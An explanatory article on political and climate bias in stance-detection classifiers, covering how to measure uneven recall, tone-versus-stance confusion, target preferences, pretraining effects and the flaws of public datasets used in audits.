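# Bias in stance detection on political and climate topics, and how to audit it

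## What a stance classifier does and when its errors count as bias

Stance detection is the task of working out from a text whether its author supports or opposes a target, which can be a politician, a party, a policy such as a carbon tax, or a claim such as "climate change is a real concern". A stance classifier is a model that does this by labelling each text "favour", "against" or "neither".

Researchers use stance classifiers to sort political messages, gauge views on COVID-19 rules and track the positions of news media, according to *Stay Tuned* (Griswold, Robbins and Pollard, 2025). *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection*, a survey by Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), adds election monitoring, public health and content moderation, which are the work of media monitors, public bodies and platforms. People who test chatbots also use stance classifiers. In *From Pretraining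 Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) used one to decide whether each written reply from a language model agreed with a political statement.

Most of these uses involve adding up the labels. If a classifier misses opponents of a policy more often than it misses supporters, the total will overstate support, and collecting more texts will not correct this.

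### The target and the three labels

The usual form of the task comes from a 2016 competition. For *SemEval-2016 Task 6*, Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2016) gathered 4,870 English tweets about six targets, including Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and the claim that climate change is a real concern. At least eight people judged whether each tweet's author supported the target, opposed it, was neutral towards it, or had left no clue. Fewer than 1% of the tweets were judged neutral, so the organisers merged "neutral" and "no clue" into "neither". A large "neither" group therefore consists mostly of texts that reveal nothing about the target, and an analyst who reports it as the undecided middle is mistaken even if the classifier labels every text correctly.

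The target has to be fixed in advance. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) defines stance as a function of a text (or its author) given a target. Changing the target can reverse the correct label. For example, a tweet defending the rights of pregnant women is in favour of "legalization of abortion" and against the "pro-life movement". The text doesn't have to name the target. About 65% of the competition's abortion tweets contained none of the obvious terms, and annotators could infer opposition to Trump from a tweet that only praised his rival Jeb Bush.

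A stance label records the inference a reader would draw from a text. *Stance Detection* (Burnham, 2023), a guide for political scientists, defines stance this way and adds that the inference depends on what the reader knows. Two tweets in the 2016 data side with the broadcaster Univision, which was then in a dispute with Trump. Annotators marked one as against Trump and the other as neutral, apparently because only those who labeled the first knew of the dispute. *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models* (Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the public statement from the private attitude behind it, and an audit that works from posts can check only the public statement. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) separates stance, a position on one subject, from ideology, a stable outlook across many. A model that predicts an author's party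 and infers their view on carbon taxes from it is doing a different task, even when the prediction is right.

### Stance and sentiment

Sentiment is the positive or negative tone of a text. It is easy to take for stance, and two invented posts about a carbon tax show the difference:

> Another summer of smoke and these cowards STILL let polluters dump carbon for free. Disgraceful. Tax it now.

> Lovely news this morning! The carbon tax is dead and my heating bill lives to fight another day. Cakes all round.

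The first post is furious but supports the tax, while the second is cheerful but opposes it. A classifier that mistook tone for stance would get both wrong, and if supporters of the tax tended to write angrily, it would consistently undercount them.

Some statements of stance have no tone. Burnham's example is "I'm voting for Joe Biden", which could come from an enthusiastic or a reluctant voter. Other texts have a clear tone but leave the stance unclear. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) gives the example of messages of grief, which may mourn Palestinian civilians or Israeli hostages. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, had more than 4,000 tweets labelled for both stance and sentiment and found that knowing a tweet's sentiment helps in classifying its stance but is not enough. This is a problem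 for the older word-list tools, which some researchers still use, because they score sentiment without considering the target. Such a tool might score "good" at 0.7, multiply by 1.15 if "very" comes before it, and average over the text.

### Two ways to build a classifier

One way to build a stance classifier is to train a model on labelled posts. People label posts about the target, and training adjusts the model until its output matches their labels. The developers then check it on posts held back from training. Burnham puts the minimum at 1,000 to 2,000 examples, balanced across the labels. The model can learn local knowledge from the labels, such as what praise for Univision implied about Trump in 2016. But the labels are specific to the target, so a new target usually requires new labelling.

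The other way is to prompt a general language model with an instruction, the target and the text. Without labelled examples this is zero-shot classification. A short prompt might run:

> Below is a social media post. What position does its author take towards the target? Reply with one word: favour, against or neither. Target: a carbon tax. Post: [text of the post]

Language models classify stance better when the prompt names the target and gives some context. In *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2024) compared such a prompt with one that only asked for the stance. The fuller prompt raised the models' average score from 0.44 to 0.57 out of 1 on the SemEval tweets, and from 0.43 to 0.49 on a set of 2016 election tweets.

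The entailment classifier falls between the two. It is a smaller model already trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another. The user supplies a hypothesis, such as "the author of this text supports a carbon tax", and the model estimates whether the post implies it. Burnham tried nine wordings of one hypothesis about Trump, and the results ranged from 0.62 to 0.66 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The narrow range is reassuring, but the test covered only one target and one model.

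Griswold and colleagues found that tuning a model on labelled posts about the target worked better than elaborate prompting. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now well behind current models, so the ranking may no longer hold. The result is still a good reason to try a tuned model before assuming that a prompt is enough.

### Counting the errors

An auditor measures a classifier's errors by comparing its output with reference labels, the labels people gave the same texts. These labels are also judgements, and annotators can disagree about them. In the 2016 competition, an average of 73% of annotators agreed with the majority label for a tweet. The average reached 82% only after the organisers set aside the tweets that annotators disagreed on most.

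The table below compares an invented classifier's output with the reference labels for 300 invented posts about a carbon tax. Each row shows how the classifier labeled the posts that share a reference label.

| Reference label | Output: favour | Output: against | Output: neither | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour (100 posts) | 80 | 5 | 15 | 0.80 |
| Against (100 posts) | 20 | 50 | 30 | 0.50 |
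| Neither (100 posts) | 10 | 5 | 85 | 0.85 |
| Precision | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.65 | |

Recall is the share of posts truly holding a stance that the classifier labels with that stance, so it runs along a row: 50 of 100 opponents, or 0.50. Precision runs down a column. The classifier gave the label "against" to 60 posts, and 50 of them deserved it, which makes 0.83. A cautious classifier can have high precision and low recall for the same label, as this one does for opponents of the tax. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

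F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

That gives F1 scores of 0.76 for favour, 0.63 for against and 0.74 for neither. Macro-F1, the average of the three, is 0.71. Accuracy, the share of posts with the right label, is 215 out of 300, or 72%.

Summary scores like these can hide a classifier's failure to detect any of the tweets on one side. The SemEval organisers scored entries by averaging F1 for favour and against over all the targets together. The winning team scored 67.8 out of 100. A baseline that gave every tweet the most common label for its target scored 65.2, and on the climate target alone it scored slightly higher than the winner, 42.1 to 41.6. About 73% of the climate test tweets were in favour and 6.5% were against, so labelling them all "favour" is about 73% accurate but finds none of the tweets against.

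### Inaccuracy, skew and a model's own leaning

A classifier's errors count as bias when they systematically favour one political side, target or group of authors. Such a classifier is skewed, whereas one that simply makes many mistakes is inaccurate. The invented classifier above is skewed. Of the posts that take a position, 100 are in favour and 100 against, but it reports 110 in favour and 60 against, which a chart would show as 65% support. A second classifier might correctly label only 60 of each hundred supporters and opponents, mistake 15 for the other side and put 25 under "neither". If it also assigns 15 of the "neither" posts to each side, its accuracy is 63%, compared with 72% for the first classifier, but it preserves the even split by reporting 90 in favour and 90 against.

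Even-handed errors can still distort the measured level of support. With 160 supporters and 40 opponents, the second classifier would report about 65% support instead of the true 80%, because mistakes in both directions make a lopsided debate look more evenly split. Unlike skew, which favors a particular side, this effect depends on the size of the majority and not on which side holds it.

A gap also has to be larger than chance would produce. With 100 posts in each group, the difference between recalls of 0.80 and 0.50 has a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain that 30-point gap, but it could explain a gap of 8 points.

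Overusing one label does not in itself make a classifier lean left or right, because the same label can indicate different sides on different targets. In American politics, a post against a carbon tax usually counts as right-leaning and a post against Trump as left-leaning, so a classifier that overuses "against" would overcount right-leaning posts on the carbon tax and left-leaning posts on Trump. The auditor therefore has to decide which political side each stance represents separately for each target. Errors can also vary with how people write. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) reports that language models wrongly linked African American dialect with opposition to Trump.

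A language model's own political leaning is different from bias in its stance classifications. Researchers measure the leaning by giving the model a political questionnaire and converting its answers into a position on a scale. A left-leaning score does not show that the model will misread right-leaning posts. The questionnaire measures which statements the model endorses, whereas stance classification requires identifying what someone else meant, which a model may do accurately even for views it doesn't endorse.

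The scores are also unreliable. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave one well-known questionnaire to eight models in 14 languages, varying the instructions, answer format and other details over 300 configurations. Most models scored as left-libertarian on average, but their scores changed with the language, phrasing and format. The smallest model scored near the centre because its answers hardly depended on the content of the statements. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, found that models asked about disputes between countries with different languages tended to back the side whose language the prompt used.

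Debevc and colleagues then tested whether a model's political leaning affects how it classifies text. Telling a model to play a Marxist or a free-marketeer could move its economic score from −7.4 to +6.9 on a scale from −10 to +10, but the same kind of role-play made only a modest difference to hate-speech detection. In a small test of sentiment on 30 topics, partisan roles lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 points, and the errors varied by topic and had no consistent direction. Neither task is stance detection, so this evidence is indirect.

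Ng and colleagues tested stance detection with models from 2023 and earlier. The performance gap between left-leaning and right-leaning posts depended on the dataset, and no model differed reliably from another. The paper's text and table of scores are inconsistent about which side's posts the models classified better in each of the two tweet datasets. In both versions, though, the advantage switched sides between datasets, which a fixed political leaning in the models would not easily produce.

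Other evidence, however, gives reason not to dismiss the concern. Feng and colleagues gave copies of one model extra training on left-wing or right-wing text, then trained each copy to detect hate speech and misinformation. The copies had similar overall scores, but their errors fell differently across identity groups and news sources. Politics in the training text can therefore affect the labels, at least in a small model of that period. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* identifies two other sources of skew, which are treating tone as stance and favoring certain people and topics.

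A questionnaire score is at most a reason to test the classifier on its actual task. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) ran a direct test, without a questionnaire, in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*. They put 1,319 politicians' names into the same 450 sentences and found that the predicted sentiment shifted in favour of left-wing politicians and against far-right ones.

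### The order of an audit

An audit begins by specifying which targets the classifier will cover, whose texts it will label, and whether anyone will act on single posts or only publish totals. Every wrong label matters to a moderator who removes posts, but a researcher tracking opinion can tolerate errors that cancel out in the totals.

The texts used in an audit should resemble those the classifier will be used on and include enough of each stance. Burnham suggests labelling enough posts to estimate performance within 5 to 10 percentage points, which often takes a few hours, and used 300 tweets in one re-analysis. If 300 tweets were drawn at random for a target like climate change in the SemEval test data, about 20 would oppose it. A recall near 0.5 measured on 20 tweets is uncertain by about 22 percentage points either way, so the auditor would have to seek out more opposing tweets.

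Next, the auditor should choose the measures before seeing any results, because a classifier can look fair on one measure and unfair on another. The auditor then compares error rates between groups of labelled posts, swaps names or parties in otherwise identical texts, and runs everything again with reworded prompts. Repair should begin only after these tests have located the skew, and the repaired classifier needs a fresh test on posts that played no part in the repair. It then needs continued monitoring, because targets, slang and models change. As Burnham warns, researchers cannot archive a proprietary model, so the version that passed the audit may not be the one producing labels a year later.

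## How a classifier comes to misread political opinions

The invented carbon-tax classifier found 80 of 100 supporters but only 50 of 100 opponents. Several faults could produce that gap. The classifier might treat an angry tone as opposition, favour one label whenever a text mentions the tax, or fail to recognise the ways opponents express their views. Each fault produces a different pattern of errors, which an auditor can look for before deciding what to repair.

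### Tone standing in for stance

A classifier that relies on tone would label a cheerful post about the end of the carbon tax "favour", although its author opposes the tax. To check for this, an auditor can group labelled posts by tone and compare recall for the same stance across the groups. If the classifier correctly identifies most angry posts by opponents but few cheerful ones, and the reverse is true for supporters, tone is influencing the labels.

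A classifier can come to rely on tone as a shortcut because tone often matches stance. *Disentangled VAD Representations via a Variational Framework for Political Stance Detection* (2025) reports a strong correlation between sentiment and stance in the SemEval tweets and in P-Stance, a collection of tweets about Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders. The link looks looser in the human tone labels for SemEval, which *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* tabulates. The tone is negative in 69% of the tweets against their target, but also in 52% of those in favour.

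From those figures, we can calculate how well a classifier would do if it used only tone. If it answered "favour" to every positive tweet, "against" to every negative one and "neither" to the rest, it would be right 47% of the time, slightly less often than a classifier that answered "against" to everything. It would identify 69% of opponents but only 40% of supporters, because people on both sides of these debates mostly write in a negative tone.

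*Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA-2-70b make this mistake on the SemEval tweets, P-Stance and VAST, a set of English texts on many topics. People had already labelled the tone of the SemEval tweets, and GPT-4 labelled the tone of the other two datasets. The researchers compared each model's recall on positive, neutral and negative posts with its recall on the whole dataset. The models leaned towards "favour" on positive posts and towards "against" on negative ones.

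One of the misread tweets plainly supported Trump, telling his critics to give up and calling their attacks stupid. The model labelled it "against" Trump, and its written explanation cited the insults as evidence of a critical attitude. Such explanations are only a clue, since a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its label.

### RStd and what it leaves out

To put a number on uneven recall, the researchers used RStd, the standard deviation of recall across the stance labels:

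RStd = √[ (1/K) × Σ (recallᵢ − mean recall)² ]

Here K is the number of labels, and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 0.9 for favour and 0.6 for both against and neither. The mean is 0.7, so the three recalls differ from it by 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. Their squares are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, which average 0.02. The square root of 0.02 is 0.141, so RStd is about 14 percentage points. A classifier with the same recall for every label would score 0.

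RStd doesn't show the political direction of a skew. It would still be 14 points if the recall of 0.9 belonged to "against" instead of "favour", which would reverse the skew. It would also be 14 points if the 0.9 belonged to "neither", even though the classifier would then find supporters and opponents equally often.

A low RStd also does not mean that a classifier works well. GPT-3.5 was about equally poor at finding each stance in the SemEval tweets about atheism. Its RStd was 5.8 points, its lowest for any target in that dataset, but its F1 score was 27.5 out of 100.

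The table gives RStd in percentage points for posts of each tone, using a prompt that simply described the task.

| Dataset | Model | Positive posts | Neutral posts | Negative posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29.4 | 25.2 | 26.8 |
| SemEval | LLaMA-2-70b | 22.2 | 23.7 | 7.6 |
| P-Stance | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.8 | 23.5 | 13.9 |
| P-Stance | LLaMA-2-70b | 33.3 | 20.0 | 16.8 |
| VAST | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.3 | 19.8 | 30.0 |
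| VAST | LLaMA-2-70b | 30.2 | 5.8 | 14.6 |

The P-Stance rows are the easiest to interpret because that dataset has only two labels, favour and against, so RStd is half the gap between the two recalls. GPT-3.5's RStd of 33.8 on positive posts therefore means a gap of about 68 points. If the model correctly labelled 95% of the positive posts that favoured the target, it correctly labelled only about 27% of the positive posts against it.

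The paper describes RStd as larger on both positive and negative posts than on neutral ones. In its results, this is true of positive posts in five of the six rows, but of negative posts in only three.

A high RStd can have causes other than tone. A classifier that overused "against" on every kind of post would score high in all three columns, and GPT-3.5 seems to do this on SemEval, where it scores 25 points even on neutral tweets. The paper averages the three columns into one score for tone bias, so the score can't separate this general overuse from an effect of tone. An auditor learns more by tracking recall for a single stance as the tone changes.

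The paper also reports that models with higher bias scores tended to have lower F1. Across 97 sets of results, the correlation was −0.40 for tone bias and −0.53 for bias about targets. This is weaker evidence of harm than it appears, because RStd and F1 both depend on recall, so some correlation would probably appear whatever caused the errors.

### Whether newer models still confuse tone with stance

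GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 are now several generations old. There is less evidence on their successors, but the problem persisted in 2025. *PolitiSky24* (Rostami, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied users of the social network Bluesky around the 2024 US election. Experts labelled the stances of 446 users towards Trump and Kamala Harris. The researchers then gave DeepSeek-V3 up to ten of each user's most relevant posts and compared its labels with the experts'.

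The model's recall was 91% for "against", 76% for "favour" and 67% for "neither", giving an RStd of about 10 points. These figures combine both candidates, so they do not show which political side the model misread more. The model labelled 19% of the "neither" cases "favour", typically when users had quoted a candidate without comment or passed on good news about a campaign. Positive words near the target's name were enough for the model to read a report as an endorsement. Rostami and colleagues also attributed a third of all errors to faulty reasoning, particularly about sarcasm and irony.

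More recent models do better on clear opinions. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested several current systems in September 2026, including on 2,584 Chinese conversations. GPT-5.6 mistook support for opposition, or the reverse, in 35 of them, Claude Sonnet 5 in 101, and the cheaper Qwen3.8-Flash in 462. A classifier fooled by the cheerful carbon-tax post would make this kind of reversal, so GPT-5.6 cannot have made that mistake often in this test.

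GPT-5.6 made 655 errors, and in 620 of them it either labeled a stance as neutral or found a stance in a neutral text. DeepSeek-V3 also made this second kind of error when it mistook good news for support. Li and colleagues did not sort the errors by tone, so it is unclear how many of the 620 had the same cause. They also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have made indirect opinions harder to interpret.

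A better test needs texts that people have labelled for both tone and stance. *What You Say and How You Say It* (Hartland, Braun and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, which is part of the EU-funded research project ActEU. The hand-coded texts cover migration, gender and climate change in nine European languages, and come from politicians, journalists and members of the public. The researchers plan to train several classifiers on these texts to find out whether sentiment biases the stance labels and which methods resist that bias best. The conference abstract gives no results, so the project is not yet evidence either way. The range of sources and languages is still valuable, because a tone that signals opposition in a tweet may be ordinary in a newspaper column or in another language.

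### A prior preference about the target

A classifier can also lean towards one answer for a particular target, whatever the post contains. The lean is easiest to see where the text offers no evidence of a stance, as in this invented example:

> Trump's speech is on every channel tonight. Two hours so far. Making tea.

When a post about Trump takes no side, the right label is "neither". But a classifier that strongly associates him with criticism may answer "against", and one that associates him with enthusiastic crowds may answer "favour". With such a preference, the direction of the errors depends on the target. Among posts that take no side, the errors might be mostly "against" for Trump and mostly "favour" for another politician, even when the posts have the same tone. A party name can have a similar effect.

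*Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* measured this by calculating RStd separately for each target. On P-Stance, GPT-3.5 scored 0.5 points for Biden, 4.8 for Sanders and 10.9 for Trump, while LLaMA-2 scored 2.7, 8.8 and 15.8. Doubling RStd gives the gap between recall on supporting posts and recall on opposing posts. For GPT-3.5, that gap was about 1 point for Biden and 22 for Trump; for LLaMA-2, it was about 5 and 32. Both models' recall was therefore much more uneven on posts about Trump. RStd does not show whether they missed more of his supporters or more of his opponents, so it cannot identify the direction of the political skew.

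The models did not always perform poorly on the same targets. On the legalisation of abortion, RStd was 27.0 points for GPT-3.5 and only 6.8 for LLaMA-2. An audit of one model is therefore a poor guide to another, even on the same posts. RStd on climate change was high for both, at 27.5 and 30.0 points, but the SemEval data contain just 26 tweets against that target, so a few posts could change the result.

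Unequal recall for a target does not prove that the model is biased for or against it, because the posts themselves differ. Trump's supporters may often defend him by insulting his critics, as in the tweet about stupid attacks. A classifier that relied on tone would miss their support, which would look like bias against Trump. An auditor can distinguish reliance on tone from bias about the target by comparing targets within posts of the same tone, or by changing only the name in a sentence, as Elbouanani and colleagues did for sentiment.

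Individual misread posts are similarly ambiguous. The paper's examples of target preference include an angry tweet accusing a "prochoice advocate" of hypocrisy over circumcision. The model wrongly labelled it in favour of legal abortion, on the grounds that the tweet's author was pro-choice. The tweet is hostile, so its tone cannot explain the label, but the model may have confused the author with the person under attack, which would be a reading error rather than a preference.

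Political bias can also come from the people who label the training data. *Uncovering Political Bias in Emotion Inference Models* (2024) found that a Polish sentiment model scored politicians' names, and sentences about them, differently depending on the politicians' affiliation. When the researchers removed texts mentioning those politicians from the training data, the differences shrank but did not disappear. They concluded that the labelers had passed their own political bias on to the model.

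That study concerns sentiment, but the same thing could happen with stance labels. If the same raters also supply the reference labels, an audit will count their biased labels as correct. Reference labels from people of differing politics would make this bias easier to catch.

### What pretraining contributes

The third fault is unfamiliarity. An invented post for the target "the Democratic Party" might consist of little more than symbols:

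> [blue heart] [wave] Bring a friend on Tuesday!

On Bluesky, a blue heart with a wave stands for a "blue wave" of Democratic victories. Rostami and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 sometimes failed to recognise such combinations. A classifier that doesn't know what the symbols mean will answer "neither". When this happens, one side's posts collect under "neither", especially those that use its own slang and symbols, and rewriting them in plain words restores the right label. Dialect and complicated wording can cause similar errors.

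Most of what a language model knows about political language comes from pretraining, when it learns to predict words in a large body of text. *Relative Counterfactual Contrastive Learning for Mitigating Pretrained Stance Bias in Stance Detection* (2024) attributes some errors in stance detection to this stage and says the resulting bias is hard to measure. Three other studies, described below, examined separate steps by which lopsided text might lead to lopsided labels. None of them tested the effect of pretraining on stance labels, so they make such an effect plausible but do not show it.

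The first step is the text a model is trained on. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the training data of three openly documented model families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Most documents had no political leaning. In the main OLMo 3 collection, the researchers' classifier marked 3.8% as left-leaning and 2.2% as right-leaning. Across all the datasets, left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 6.3 times as common as right-leaning ones. The ratio was highest in the examples used after pretraining to teach OLMo 3 to follow instructions.

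The classifier used for this count was itself skewed. On a set of news articles, it correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning texts but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and it usually labeled the rest neutral. The true imbalance may therefore be larger than reported.

Ceron and colleagues then asked the models about 239 policy statements and compared the answers with the positions in the models' training data. The correlation averaged 0.88, but each calculation used only eight policy areas, and Pythia's correlation was not statistically significant. A correlation cannot show that the training documents caused the answers. The answers, like a questionnaire score, show only what a model endorses.

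A second step is how well a model predicts each side's language. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured this with perplexity. For a text of L tokens (words or pieces of words) to which the model gives a total probability P, it is:

Perplexity = P^(−1/L)

If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. A higher perplexity means the text was less expected.

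Lerner and Yvon tested five base models and an instruction-tuned version of each. The texts covered 37 languages and came from party programmes, debates in national parliaments and proceedings of the European Parliament. In most of the languages, how well a model predicted a text depended on which party the text came from.

The researchers could also rank party families in ten languages, on a scale from 0 to 4 where equal treatment would give every family 2. Social democrats scored between 3.0 and 3.3, which means the models predicted their texts best or nearly best in most languages. Nationalist and radical-right parties scored between 0.4 and 0.8. But conservative parties also scored above 2, so the pattern is not simply left against right. The largest base model had a perplexity of about 18 for both the main centre-left and the main centre-right group in the European Parliament, compared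 with 21 for the Greens.

Perplexity rankings were almost identical between each base model and its instruction-trained version, which suggests that the differences arise in pretraining. Groups with higher perplexity also tended to get worse machine translations. It is less clear whether the differences affect stance labels, because a text such as an eccentric insult can be hard to predict word by word and still have an obvious stance. The texts were also formal, and the differences may not be the same on social media. To test whether perplexity affects stance labels, an auditor can check whether recall falls as perplexity rises among posts from the same side.

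The third step is from partisan text to a classifier's errors. The best evidence for it is still the older experiment by Feng and colleagues, who trained copies of RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, on partisan text and then trained them to detect hate speech and misinformation. The partisan text came from left-leaning or right-leaning news or Reddit forums, after a filter had removed potentially hateful content. Only this text differed between the copies, so the experiment can show cause and effect, which the other two studies cannot.

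Overall scores differed most on misinformation. Accuracy averaged over the classes ranged from 86.0% for the copy of RoBERTa trained on right-leaning Reddit forums to 88.6% for the copy trained on left-leaning news. The original RoBERTa scored 88.8%.

Copies of the model trained on left-leaning text were stricter about misinformation from right-leaning outlets and more lenient towards outlets such as CNN and *The New York Times*. Copies trained on right-leaning text did the reverse. For example, both right-trained copies accepted a false statement by Trump about crime that the left-trained copies caught, while both left-trained copies accepted a false statement by Sanders about water prices that the right-trained copies caught.

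The differences on hate speech were smaller and less consistent. The copy trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 on hate speech against Black people, and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit forums scored 88.0. On hate speech against men, the two right-trained copies had the best and worst scores of the four. Gaps of one to three points are hard to interpret because repeated runs of the same model vary by up to about half a point overall, and probably by more within a single group.

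The comparison with hate speech and misinformation is also limited because judging whether a statement is hateful or false depends more on beliefs about the world than classifying stance does, and partisan text may change those beliefs. The experiment would still be easy to adapt to stance. Researchers could train partisan copies of a current model on the same stance-labelled posts, then compare how many supporters and opponents of each target the copies find.

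## Choosing test texts: the political datasets and their flaws

To compare recall across tones, targets or political sides, an auditor needs posts with reference labels, either from a public dataset or newly collected. A public set is cheap and allows comparison with published results, but it should cover the same politicians or parties, the same kind of text and the same language as the classifier handles, from roughly the same period. It also needs enough supporters and opponents on each political side, and labels from people, not a model. None of the six sets below meets all these conditions for a classifier in use at the end of 2026, so most audits will need some new posts.

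### Six public sets

For the SemEval dataset, Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2016), in *A Dataset for Detecting Stance in Tweets*, searched for tweets ending in a supportive hashtag, a hostile one such as #HillNo, or an ambiguous one such as #Hillary2016. They then deleted these hashtags so that a classifier could not infer the stance from them. This left some tweets with no mention of their target. One tweet against Clinton, for example, only demands answers about Benghazi and backs Jeb Bush.

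*A Dataset for Multi-Target Stance Classification* (Sobhani, Inkpen and Zhu, 2017) introduced Elections2016, a set of 4,455 tweets labelled for stance towards two candidates at once: Trump and Clinton, Trump and Ted Cruz, or Clinton and Bernie Sanders. The file contains tweet IDs instead of texts, so an auditor has to download the tweets again. Some may no longer be available, and if one side has deleted more of its tweets than the other, the remaining set will under-represent that side.

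*P-Stance* (Li, Sosea and colleagues, 2021) is much larger, with 21,574 tweets from the 2020 campaign about Trump, Biden and Sanders. These were selected from an initial 10,000 tweets per politician, each judged by three US crowd workers. They average 30 words, compared with 17 in SemEval, and refer to the politicians less directly.

The VAST texts are reader comments from the debate section of *The New York Times*, labelled in an earlier collection for agreement with set position statements. *Zero-Shot Stance Detection* (2020) extracted topics automatically from those statements, then asked crowd workers to add topics and label stances. The set is useful for testing a classifier on unfamiliar targets, but less useful for measuring recall on any one politician.

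BASIL contains 300 news articles, in which Fan, White and colleagues (2019) marked 1,727 passages that could sway readers through loaded wording or the choice of facts (*In Plain Sight*). Fox News, *The New York Times* and the *Huffington Post* each supplied one article on each of 100 events. The articles also carry left, centre or right labels, which describe the slant of the coverage, not a position towards a target. These labels partly follow the outlet. *Detecting Media Bias in News Articles using Gaussian Bias Distributions* (2020) counted 50 right-leaning articles from Fox and 10 from the *Huffington Post*. A classifier could therefore do better than chance by recognising an outlet's style. An auditor can check for this by comparing articles within each outlet.

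It is also less clear whose stance to label in news articles. *Generative Entity-to-Entity Stance Detection with Knowledge Graph Augmentation* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2022) labels who supported or opposed whom in 609 US political articles. The article's author held the stance in only 9.1% of the 10,619 annotations. In most of the rest, the stance belonged to a person or organisation in the story, so a classifier that doesn't identify who holds each stance could attribute a politician's attack to the journalist who quoted it.

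PolitiSky24, the Bluesky set, labels users instead of posts. Rostami and colleagues had experts label only 445 users per candidate. DeepSeek-V3 labelled the other 8,022, so an auditor who used its labels as the reference would be measuring agreement with DeepSeek-V3. Among the users the experts also labelled, the model marked 29 as Trump supporters, but the experts agreed on only 14. If its precision was similar in the full set, about half of the 345 users it marked as Trump supporters were mislabelled.

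The table gives the label counts and, for Elections2016 and BASIL, the number of stances Ng and colleagues classed as right-leaning or left-leaning. Their BASIL total exceeds the number of articles, so they must have counted something other than whole articles.

| Dataset | Target | Favour | Against | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2016 Task 6 | Hillary Clinton | 163 | 565 | 256 |
| | Donald Trump | 148 | 299 | 260 |
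| | Legalisation of abortion | 167 | 544 | 222 |
| | Feminist movement | 268 | 511 | 170 |
| | Atheism | 124 | 464 | 145 |
| | Climate change is a real concern | 335 | 26 | 203 |
| Elections2016 | Trump or Clinton: 1,111 right-leaning, 690 left-leaning | – | – | – |
| P-Stance | Donald Trump | 3,663 | 4,290 | removed |
| | Joe Biden | 3,217 | 4,079 | removed |
| | Bernie Sanders | 3,551 | 2,774 | removed |
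| VAST | Many topics | 6,952 | 7,297 | 4,296 |
| BASIL | US politics: 153 right-leaning, 170 left-leaning | – | – | – |
| PolitiSky24, human labels | Donald Trump | 16 | 390 | 39 |
| | Kamala Harris | 219 | 50 | 176 |
| PolitiSky24, DeepSeek-V3 labels | Donald Trump | 345 | 6,759 | 918 |
| | Kamala Harris | 2,726 | 1,073 | 4,223 |

### When "against" always means right-wing

Ng and colleagues looked for political bias by sorting the stances on five SemEval targets into left-leaning and right-leaning. They counted opposition to Clinton, feminism, legal abortion, atheism and the climate claim as right-leaning and support for them as left-leaning, so political side could not be separated from stance label.

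Suppose a classifier has a recall of 0.80 for "favour" and 0.60 for "against", whatever the target. On these tweets it would find 80% of the left-leaning stances and 60% of the right-leaning ones, so it would appear biased against the right. On the SemEval tweets about Trump, where opposition is left-leaning, the same classifier would appear biased against the left. The gap that Ng and colleagues found on SemEval may therefore reflect a general difficulty with one label.

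An auditor can spot this problem by counting the test posts by side and stance. Even with the Trump tweets added, SemEval has 2,110 right-leaning posts labelled "against" and only 148 labelled "favour". Comparing posts with the same label is fairer, with right-leaning supporters set against left-leaning supporters and right-leaning opponents against left-leaning opponents. Averaging the differences from these two comparisons gives an overall partisan gap, which would be zero for the classifier in the example.

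P-Stance suits this comparison better because it has similar numbers of posts about each politician, with 3,663 supporting Trump and 3,217 supporting Biden, and 4,290 opposing Trump and 4,079 opposing Biden. But each comparison is still between two different politicians, and people may write about Trump in ways that are harder to interpret. A new test set should therefore include several politicians from each side.

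A stance also doesn't always reveal the author's politics. Someone who attacked Biden during the 2020 primaries might have supported Sanders. To test whether the classifier treats Republicans and Democrats equally, the auditor needs separate evidence of each author's party, such as a statement in their profile.

### Missing posts and lopsided counts

P-Stance has no "neither" posts because Li and colleagues removed them after annotators struggled to agree on them. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is the level expected by chance), rose from 0.60 to 0.81 when only "favour" and "against" counted. P-Stance can therefore show that a classifier misses a politician's supporters, but not that it assigns a stance to neutral posts, for example by labelling every neutral news item about Trump "against".

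SemEval kept its "neither" tweets but excluded the roughly one quarter of all tweets on which fewer than 60% of annotators agreed. These are probably harder for a classifier too, so scores on the remaining tweets are likely too high. Selecting tweets by hashtag may also inflate scores, since people who use campaign slogans tend to make their position clear. Rostami and colleagues acknowledge this about their own sample.

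An auditor can check how much a public dataset leaves out by comparing it with about 200 posts drawn at random from the stream the classifier will handle. If the share of posts that are ambiguous or take no position is much higher in the sample than in the dataset, the test set needs more such posts.

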